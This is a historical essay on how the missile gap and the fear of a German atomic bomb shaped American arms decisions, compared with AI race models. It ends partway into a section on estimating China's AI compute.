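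By 1960 the lack of evidence was harder to explain. An interagency group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated four others as possible and none as probable. A National Security Agency veteran says in a memoir released by the Department of Defense that the group told Dulles Tyuratam was the only operational site. Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

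The Air Force thought the searches were missing Soviet missiles. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command even gave briefings about ICBMs hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. On that reasoning, a photograph showing no missiles could never count as evidence against a large Soviet force. The Army objected in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The Army argued that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that dismissing it "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

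Each service had a budgetary interest in its own estimate of the Soviet missile force. A large force justified more bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while a small one left more money for the Army and Navy. Kaplan says this was one reason few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low estimates seriously. The Navy's intelligence office also had a poor record, since its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

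But the services' interests cannot explain the whole error. Kaplan dates the low Army and Navy figures to February 1960, but in that month's estimate both services still expected about 140 launchers in mid-1961, 35 times the actual number. Their low figures came only in August. The CIA had no bombers or missiles of its own to protect, yet its August forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times the actual number.

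Secrecy within the government made the misjudgment worse. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to outside contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that developed much of American nuclear strategy. RAND's analysts then saw only the figures from the Air Force and the Strategic Air Command. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions against Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

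Congress had a similar problem. Kaplan says the Democrats who attacked Eisenhower's defence policy heard mainly the Air Force's figures and knew nothing of the U-2. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. But he would not explain his doubts in public because doing so would have revealed the U-2 flights. The Soviets had already tracked the planes on radar and protested, so the secrecy mainly kept American voters and legislators from learning how little the flights had found.

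Democrats also stood to gain from the alarm. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, exaggerating Sputnik and the Gaither report served those who hoped to win the presidency in 1960. By that year, 47% of Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missile and rocket production, History News Network reports.

Soviet deception worked because many Americans had reasons to believe it and nobody could check it. American analysts recognised part of the bluff. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) observed that Soviet leaders had begun to use their ICBMs for intimidation before they had any ready to fire, but it still estimated the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers.

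### Satellites and a spy

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Flights over the Soviet Union ended after that. Parkinson and Potter believe that the flight would have identified launch facilities at both sites and shown that a second type of ICBM was coming.

A secret satellite programme, Corona, was already close to replacing the U-2. After repeated failures, a Corona satellite returned 20 pounds of exposed film in August 1960. That mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, though in less detail. In December another mission photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

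Other evidence came from an accident and a spy. On 24 October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam. Moscow Radio said the head of the missile forces had died in an air crash, but American analysts noticed unusual flights to the test range, and informants later described an explosion that killed or injured hundreds of people. The analysts gradually worked out that the Soviets were testing a successor to the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed.

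In their June 1961 estimate, the agencies could not tell whether the lack of confirmed sites meant that the Soviets had few missiles or that American coverage was poor. Satellite photographs taken in June and July revealed two ICBM complexes, which showed the agencies what to look for. Many of the places they had suspected turned out to have no missiles. In September, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

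By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. The June estimate implied at least ten operational complexes. If there had been ten, each with an even chance of appearing clearly in the photographs, the chance of finding no more than one would have been about 1%. With only two complexes, it would have been 75%. Covering half of the likely areas was therefore enough to make a large force very unlikely, but a few sites could still have gone undetected, which is why the new range went as high as 25. This calculation assumes that the Soviets had not managed to put their sites mainly where the satellites could not see them.

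The September forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the Soviets had 91. The Air Force still dissented and expected about 250.

The correction came 13 months after the first Corona film and reached the public unevenly. In February 1961 the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, reported the new figures in *The Washington Post* four days after the September estimate. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, officially announced the American lead in a speech in October. Bird and Bird say the corrected estimate gave the government a basis for reorganising its weapons programmes in 1962 and 1963, more than four years after Sputnik.

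### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy used the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958 and campaigned on it in 1960. Historians disagree about whether he believed in it. Day shows in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy had access to intelligence, because Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles and other subjects on 23 July 1960. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap, and that Eisenhower told him so again the day before he took office. When reporters asked about the gap on 8 February 1961, Kennedy said it was too early to judge, which Reeves calls a lie. The historian Martin Walker, quoted by History News Network, also says Kennedy knew there was no gap.

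The declassified estimates make the stronger version of this charge doubtful. Nine days after Dulles briefed Kennedy, the agencies issued their August 1960 estimate, in which Dulles endorsed a forecast of 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The agencies also warned that the Soviets could threaten the Strategic Air Command's bases by early 1961. If Dulles told Kennedy what he believed, he described a small Soviet force that would soon be large. Kennedy could have come away believing that a gap was coming, as Symington and the Air Force were telling him.

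By February 1961 Kennedy had much less excuse for claiming there was a missile gap. During the transition a scientific adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that the gap was a fiction, and McNamara had said much the same to the press. But the intelligence agencies' official estimate four months later was still too high by at least 46 Soviet launchers, so they had not yet settled the question. On this evidence, it seems more likely that Kennedy overstated an uncertain danger because it helped him as a candidate, and was slow to correct himself as president, than that he knew the truth all along.

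In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of how the belief in the missile gap had arisen. He might have asked because he felt that the estimates had misled him, or because he wanted a record that defended his campaign.

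## What did the missile gap, and its exposure, lead each side to do?

In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy said that the most critical years of the missile gap would probably be 1960 to 1964. The United States bought most of its long-range missile force during those years. The dates of the orders only partly support the claim that a false belief in the gap caused these purchases.

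### What Washington ordered, and when

Most of the new force consisted of Minuteman and Polaris missiles. Minuteman was a solid-fuelled ICBM that could be kept ready to launch in an underground silo. Polaris was a shorter-range missile launched from submerged submarines, which carried 16 each. Eisenhower's administration approved Minuteman and sped up Polaris in the months after Sputnik, when fear of Soviet missiles was rising fast, so the imagined gap probably did influence the start of the buildup.

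Kennedy wanted more of both. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* of March 1961, he said he had ordered some changes in January and then a reappraisal of the whole defence strategy. Time's *Defense* reported that this resulted in ten more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and 150 more Minutemen, with a stand-by production line. But the Air Force Historical Foundation records that three squadrons of Minutemen in silos replaced three mobile squadrons, and that Kennedy also cut two squadrons of Titans, an older ICBM. The net increase in ICBMs was therefore well below 150.

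The table shows how the plans grew. The January figures are what remains after subtracting Kennedy's March additions.

| Date | Minutemen | Polaris submarines | What officials believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | About 450 in silos, plus mobile missiles | 19 | The agencies expected a large Soviet force |
| March 1961 | 600 in silos | 29 | McNamara had found no gap, but the agencies had not cut their estimate |
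| September 1961 | 900 in silos and 100 mobile, by mid-1967 | 41 | The agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers |
| September 1967 (in place) | 1,000 in silos | 41 | The gap had never existed |

About two thirds of the missiles that Kennedy and his successor added to Eisenhower's plans were added after March 1961. The timing of these decisions doesn't show what the government would have done without the scare. Eisenhower's last budget set no final total, and another president might have added missiles too.

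The March decisions are the hardest to classify. McNamara later said that he and Gilpatric found within three or four weeks of taking office that the gap favoured the United States. His budget review from that period, which the Office of the Historian has published, recommended speeding up Polaris and building enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production. He justified this by the weakness of the existing force. American bombers stood on about 60 bases, and only a third of the bombers were on 15-minute alert. He wrote that deterrence depended on being able to strike back after an attack, and hardly at all on how missile numbers compared beforehand. But the agencies were forecasting hundreds of Soviet launchers by 1963, so officials who no longer believed in a current gap could still fear a future one.

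### Why the plans kept growing

By September 1961 the United States could no longer justify a missile buildup by claiming that it was behind. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, which was higher than the agencies' newest figure. He still proposed a force of 1,887 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by mid-1967. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. He thought their version, which included extra aircraft, would cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroy few additional targets.

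McNamara later explained his choice as insurance. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview for a television history, he said that new missiles took five to seven years to design, build and deploy, so he had to guess at the Soviet force that far ahead. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". He recalled that Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, wanted about 400 Minutemen; Kaysen had probably planned for the most likely case instead. In 1967, President Johnson told a private gathering that satellites had shown American guesses to be far off and that the country had built things it did not need.

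McNamara's 1961 draft fits this account poorly. He wrote that even if the Air Force's highest forecast came true, the two countries would have about 850 ICBMs each in mid-1964, and the United States would be well ahead in everything else. He was also confident of detecting a larger Soviet buildup in time to respond, because an expanded production line could deliver extra Minutemen in about 26 months. The United States therefore had less reason to buy all the extra missiles in advance as insurance.

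Most of Kennedy's advisers saw this at the time. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), they reported that the proposed forces seemed larger than military needs alone could justify. They asked whether 29 submarines threatening about 150 Soviet cities would deter Moscow as well as 41 threatening 200. They also asked whether the larger force might provoke a Soviet buildup, and admitted that they could not answer with any confidence.

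McNamara's desire for superiority is part of the answer. He rejected "minimum deterrence", a force able only to destroy Soviet cities in retaliation, because he also wanted to hit Soviet bomber bases and missile sites to limit the damage from further strikes. He also rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union by striking first. He thought this was almost certainly impossible, and likely to start an arms race because Moscow would find it intolerable. Others were more tempted by a first-strike force. The American Prospect (1994) published the record of a July 1961 briefing at which some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected a window for a successful first strike in late 1963.

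Within the limits he had set, McNamara favored a large strategic force. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes a tape from December 1962 on which McNamara advises Kennedy to take the requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". In 1963 McNamara told senators that the number of warheads in the alert force had doubled in two years. According to Time, he also told them that the United States would maintain or even increase its superiority.

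Bargaining helps explain why the final number was 1,000 and not 400 or 3,000. McNamara recalled that the head of the Strategic Air Command had wanted 10,000 Minutemen and that the Air Force's chief of staff had cut this to 3,000. Gilpatric remembered a request for 2,000 and months of argument. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he attributed the Air Force's zeal partly to fear that the Navy was getting ahead in missiles. When Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg toured the missile sites to settle some strikes, Air Force officers won him over so completely that he went straight to Kennedy to say McNamara was wrong.

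Congress was pushing for more missiles too. David Halberstam writes in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that McNamara told Kennedy 950 missiles was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". The political scientist Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), likewise attributes the size of the force mainly to politics and bargaining rather than to a calculation of what deterrence required.

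The best contemporary evidence for this view is a 1963 critique of the Pentagon's plans, probably by Kaysen, in the papers of the Office of the Historian. It compares three years of proposals, in which McNamara justified the 1961 force by its ability to hit Soviet military targets, the 1962 force by its ability to limit damage to the United States, and the 1963 force by "assured destruction" of Soviet society. The planned totals changed little, at 1,987, 2,163 and 1,972 missiles, while the estimated number of urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750. Kaysen, if he was the author, suspected that the planned totals might be the lowest the services would accept.

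He also attacked the worst-case reasoning. The Pentagon now wanted 1,200 Minutemen rather than 950, and its case for the extra missiles assumed that six separate things would all go badly. Even if each had a 50% chance of going badly, the chance of all six doing so was one in 64. The extra 250 missiles would cost about a billion dollars over five years and raise the expected share of Soviet citizens killed from 68% to 71%. Yet he did not press for a cut, because the saving in the next budget would be small and he did not want to give an election issue to supporters of Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican senator.

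His reluctance suggests that the scare's most lasting effect may have been on public opinion. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that American strength was slipping, and the advisers who wrote to him in November 1961 expected to need a major effort to convince the public that security did not require ever more missiles. The imagined gap helped start the buildup and gave it political support, but it cannot explain why the government raised its Minuteman target from 600 to 1,000 after learning that the gap did not exist. Bargaining and the wish for superiority explain that increase better.

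### Why Washington revealed the Soviet weakness

The Soviet Union was actually the one behind in the missile race. In mid-1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs and 80 Polaris missiles, while the Soviet Union had four launchers. Khrushchev had hidden this by boasting, and as long as Americans believed him, he could use missiles he did not have as leverage for his demands over West Berlin, the Western-held part of Berlin, which lay inside East Germany.

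On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric took that advantage away. He told the Business Council, a group of company executives, in Hot Springs, Virginia, that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. He did not mention the satellites. Time noted that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. Bundy had drafted parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had made changes.

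Gilpatric later gave two reasons for the speech. The administration wanted to convince Moscow that it was ready for any threat to Berlin. It also wanted its European allies to pay for larger conventional armies, so that NATO could meet a limited attack without immediately using nuclear weapons. He flew to Europe straight afterwards and found that the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

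The speech's effect on the Berlin crisis is harder to see. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement on 17 October, four days before the speech, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the city's border on 27 October, six days after it.

### Did the exposure lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and the American discovery of them in October brought the two countries close to war. In his 1967 memoir *To Move a Nation*, Roger Hilsman, who had run the State Department's intelligence bureau, linked the deployment to the American disclosures. He argued that Soviet leaders had always known they were behind, but now they learned that the Americans knew it too.

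Khrushchev could no longer rely on a bluff, which had cost far less than a missile force, and building enough ICBMs to replace it would take years. He had plenty of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could not reach the United States from Soviet territory but could from Cuba. The Soviets planned about 40 launchers there, slightly more than the 38 ICBM launchers they had at home in mid-1962. The deployment could have quickly doubled the number of land-based launchers that threatened American cities.

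McNamara later estimated that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads in the early 1960s and the Soviets about 300. Few on either side were on missiles, but the Soviet missiles were unprotected, and he thought a Soviet leader who expected an attack might fire first rather than lose the weapons. When the journalist Stewart Alsop told him that the Soviets were beginning to protect their missile sites, McNamara replied "thank God", and a Republican senator demanded his resignation. A lagging side that knows its rival can see its weakness may become more dangerous in a crisis, even if it has no wish to attack.

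Khrushchev had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba:

- He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. American-backed exiles had invaded Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and Washington was still trying to overthrow Castro by covert means. Khrushchev gave this as his main motive in his memoirs, though he added that the missiles would have helped to even up the balance of power.
- The United States had placed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, within range of Soviet cities, and he resented it.
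- Missiles in Cuba might have strengthened his hand over Berlin. Gilpatric himself told WGBH that he had not seen them as a major strategic move but as an important tactical step that would complicate American efforts in NATO and Berlin.

In *One Hell of a Gamble*, a 1997 history that draws on Soviet archives, Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali give weight to both the fear of losing Cuba and the nuclear balance in explaining why Khrushchev sent missiles there. Protecting Castro does not by itself explain the choice of weapon, since the troops and short-range arms Khrushchev also sent might have deterred an invasion on their own. Missiles that could hit Washington make more sense as a remedy for Soviet strategic weakness.

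But Khrushchev would have been short of ICBMs in 1962 even if Gilpatric had never spoken, and McNamara had already told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. Khrushchev settled on the Cuban plan about seven months after Gilpatric's speech, which fits Hilsman's argument but doesn't prove it. The exposure probably made the gamble more attractive by removing the easier option of bluffing, but no evidence separates its effect from that of the missile shortage itself. The officials who chose disclosure do not seem to have foreseen this response. McNamara said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara, 1986* that he had not thought it probable that Moscow would put missiles in Cuba.

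### From overestimating to underestimating

After the crisis the Soviets built the ICBM force that Americans had once imagined, and this time American officials were slow to expect it. In April 1965 McNamara said publicly that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to match the United States. In 1972, when the two countries signed their first agreement to limit strategic missiles, the Soviets had about 1,600 ICBM launchers built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

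In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, built an attack on official thinking around these errors. He compared the forecasts that secretaries of defence had published since 1962 with what the Soviets then deployed. By his count, even the high end of the forecast was too low in 42 of 51 cases. He also attacked the theory, which McNamara had set out in 1967, that each side's buildup forces the other to respond. Krepon points out that Wohlstetter did not deny that the two countries were competing, but complained that the United States was not competing hard enough. Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, doubted the theory for another reason: "when we slow down, the Soviets build up."

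Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made analysts reluctant to forecast large Soviet forces again, but much of the error has a simpler explanation. Satellites could count silos that existed or were under construction, and by September 1961 they had made the count of current launchers fairly accurate, but they could not show what Soviet leaders would later decide to build. McNamara had written in his 1961 draft that the future Soviet force would depend on decisions not yet made, and that American choices would influence them.

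Wohlstetter's criticism helped bring about Team B, an exercise in which outside experts reassessed the CIA's evidence. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, approved it in May 1976. The exercise had three panels, but the name "Team B" came to mean the one on Soviet strategy, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. His panel concluded that the intelligence agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet power and ambition, and that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war.

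Team B suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on the Soviet military, later found that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that its corrections on several important points always made the threat look larger. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet nuclear strategy, and the historian Derek Leebaert has argued that Russian sources support it on the key issues.

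The choice of experts made a high estimate likely. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, complained that everyone on Pipes's panel had made a career of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, thinks outside scrutiny was a sensible idea, but that the government gave control of the exercise to outspoken critics of its policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Over two decades, American estimates went from too high to too low, and then, with Team B, to too high again. Critics who set out to correct a known bias could not tell when they had corrected it enough.

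### How far the missile case applies to technology races

In the AI race models, a racer that hurries its work makes the finished technology more dangerous for everyone. Hurried work on missiles carried no comparable risk. The 1960 explosion at Tyuratam was a terrible accident, but it could not have destroyed both countries. The shared danger came from using the weapons, and a faster programme sometimes reduced it. McNamara wanted Polaris and silo-based Minutemen quickly because they could survive an attack, so a president would not have to decide within minutes whether to launch. Because speed and safety partly went together, the case cannot test the trade-off between them.

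The missile race had no finish line either. Both countries knew how to build an ICBM by 1960, and after that they competed mainly over how many to buy. Each extra hundred missiles added less than the hundred before, as McNamara repeatedly told the Air Force. A country that fell a year behind could still deter its rival and catch up later, which might not be true of a state that came second to superintelligence.

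The missile gap is useful evidence of how governments respond to news about a gap. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that finds its lead is larger than it thought immediately becomes more careful. Washington learned that it was far ahead but kept adding missiles, because budgets and the expectations of rival services and voters were still based on the earlier belief that it was behind. In the same model, the laggard can do nothing useful once everyone knows it is far behind. Khrushchev, however, responded by placing missiles in Cuba, which nearly led to a nuclear war.

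## Did learning that Germany had no atomic bomb slow the Manhattan Project?

The United States kept adding missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, but the Soviet Union was still building missiles too. During the Second World War, the United States learned that Germany had hardly been racing to build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one first. In November 1944, Allied investigators concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The project continued and tested its first bomb eight months later.

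### Why the Allies feared a German lead

Two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom in December 1938, and by the following spring the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. The Nuclear Museum reports that many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. Later in the war, Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors, and the Germans quickly rebuilt it. HistoryNet counts the quick rebuilding among the good reasons to worry.

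These facts showed that Germany had the knowledge and the interest, but nobody had seen it building a bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence on German work. He assumed that German scientists had reached the same conclusions and acted on them. The assumption also suited him, because he wanted the American project to go faster.

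### How far Germany got

Compton was right about what the Germans knew. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that by July 1940 they had realized plutonium might fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did.

But they judged a bomb much harder to build. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, gives two practical reasons why Germany decided against a large programme in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The essay also gives a third reason, that Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, but this rests on Speer's later account, and the first two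 reasons were enough to explain the decision. That same summer, the Americans moved from research to production.

The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had noticed the plutonium route, but *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) finds that they did no work on plutonium or on a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the Manhattan Project's costs, staff and facilities as a guide and concludes that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's technical and economic means.

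Even Germany's reliance on heavy water was partly a sign of weakness. According to Ord, German scientists mismeasured graphite, which American reactors used, and ruled it out. They then depended on a single source of heavy water, which the Allies kept sabotaging.

The Germans misjudged the race too. After the war the British held ten German physicists at a country house, Farm Hall, and secretly recorded them. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed, according to the transcript in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013). Bernstein and Cassidy write in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995) that the physicists had believed they were far ahead. The physicists soon began to claim that they had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. Bernstein and Cassidy call this story self-serving, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS,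 1994) repeated it as fact. The physicists' recorded disbelief is better evidence than their later explanation.

### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, when American fear of Germany was at its height, a small group of physicists in Berkeley raised the possibility that their bomb could burn the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat more air and cause more fusions. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss it with Compton.

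A fusion fire in air would keep burning only if it gained energy faster than it lost it. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin worked this out in a secret report. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the safety factor. The fire would go out if the safety factor was above one. It fell as the temperature rose, but in their calculations it always stayed above one.

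Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists estimated it from the size of the nuclei and their electrical repulsion. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure it and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed.

The report dates from 1946, a year after the first test. Most accounts of the earlier checks rely on memory. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said he had looked at the problem in 1942, found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay the bomb, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's account.

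The famous odds are even less reliable. They come from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. In Horgan's summary, Compton approved the test after calculating a risk of slightly less than one in three million. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage from Buck that gives the highest risk he would have accepted as about three in one million, which is about nine times Horgan's figure. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

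Fear of Germany could have affected the decision either way. Ord points out that if Teller was right, a secret German bomb could have started the fire just as easily, so stopping the American project would not have removed the danger. Compton remembered thinking that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which corresponds to an enmity below 1 in the race models.

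Wartime secrecy did more to weaken the check. No outsider reviewed the calculations, and Ord thinks the scientists were open to wishful thinking because their country wanted the weapon. He wishes a second team had worked on the problem independently. He is cautious because of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. Los Alamos scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the bomb released three times the energy they had predicted.

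Still, the race with Germany cannot explain why the first test went ahead on 16 July 1945 without the fusion measurements, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. The physicists seem to have gone ahead because they believed the calculations. Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere never crossed his mind at the test, and that Enrico Fermi had jokingly offered to take bets on it.

### How the fear of Germany faded

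The Allies gradually stopped believing in a German bomb, and they did so at different times:

| Date | Who | What they thought | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton | Germany might use atomic bombs in 1943 | His memo |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | The German project was going nowhere | Later histories |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but it was still possible | His letter to a British field marshal |
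| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, Secretary of War | The United States was probably in a race | Papers of his adviser Vannevar Bush |
| June 1944 | Stimson | The United States had been in a race early on | Bush's papers |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' chief scientist | Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon | His 1947 book |

The British had a source inside Germany, a chemist at a scientific publisher, and easily kept track of Heisenberg. They saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. Groves agreed that the evidence suggested Germany was not building a bomb, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while doubts remained. He wanted an explanation for reports that Germany had enough raw material and for its scientists' early interest in the subject.

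Groves wanted proof that Germany had no atomic bomb, and only an occupying army could supply it. That was a defensible standard for a general when an atomic attack on London seemed possible, but it also meant that two years of increasingly reassuring evidence gave him no reason to slow down.

The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, found the proof that Germany had no atomic bomb. In November 1944 the team entered Strasbourg, where Germany had placed several nuclear scientists at the university, and Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers. The team also inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Wellerstein thinks Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the remaining German scientists and equipment. Stan Norris, a biographer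 of Groves, dates his conviction to the end of November or early December 1944.

Norris made that point in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). He added that Groves tried to limit who heard about the finding so the scientists would keep working, and that it is unclear how far the news spread.

### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He explained why he left the project in a 1985 article, which the Nuclear Museum reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. He wrote that he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory and had no reason to stay once it was evident that Germany had abandoned its project. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, but he stayed another eight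 months. He later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the Alsos findings had made him decide to leave.

The date of Rotblat's departure is certain, but the evidence for his motive is his own account, given four decades later. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that the project pushed him out. In December 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief was a known communist. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, could ease his own position by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat wrote that he had left personal factors out of his story and that they were not unimportant. Brown's explanation and Rotblat's could both be true.

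His departure could not start a wider debate because the security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

### Why the project went on

Rotblat asked why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave. The most common answer he heard was that they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists at the laboratory had no moral qualms and left decisions about how their work was used to others.

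Money already spent may have mattered to officials, though Rotblat did not mention it. The government had spent about $15 million on atomic research in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three. Much of that went on plants that cost far more to build than to run. By Ord's figures, the largest method of enriching uranium took 27% of the budget, and 89% of that paid for building the plant. Running it took about 3% of the budget, so closing a finished plant would have saved little.

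This is how a race can continue after the belief that started it is gone. While people fear a rival, they fund factories and recruit thousands of staff. By the time the fear fades, finishing costs much less than starting did, the staff have their own reasons to continue, and the person best placed to announce that the rival has dropped out is also the person who most wants the work to go on.

The war with Japan offers a simpler explanation. An official who had never worried about Germany would still have wanted a weapon that might end the fighting in the Pacific. As early as June 1943, Bush and President Roosevelt had discussed using the bomb against Japan. In Wellerstein's view, the project's purpose gradually changed from deterring a German bomb to striking a country that had none. For the months between Goudsmit's finding and Hiroshima, the war with Japan explains the government's choice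 to continue at least as well as momentum does.

Japan's surrender did not end the work. The United States tested more bombs in 1946, with the Soviet Union as the likely enemy. Each time one reason for the bomb disappeared, there was another, so the government never had to decide whether it wanted the bomb without an enemy. Some scientists did change their position. Seventy of them signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard in July 1945. They recalled that the aim had been defence against Germany and asked for limits on using the bomb against Japan, but did not ask for the project to stop.

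In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein, who had signed a 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to act, as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord still thinks racing was a reasonable way to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb, given what people knew. But he also thinks racing sped up the next race. The Soviet project had about 20 scientists in 1943. Its spies obtained detailed plans from Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

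## How well can outsiders measure China's AI compute?

American analysts settled the missile gap question by looking for Soviet launch sites in satellite photographs. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the images don't show the chips inside. Chinese companies also use some chips located in other countries, and smugglers have hidden others.

The most detailed public count is a spring 2026 estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It adds up chips that China bought legally from foreign companies, chips made in China, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

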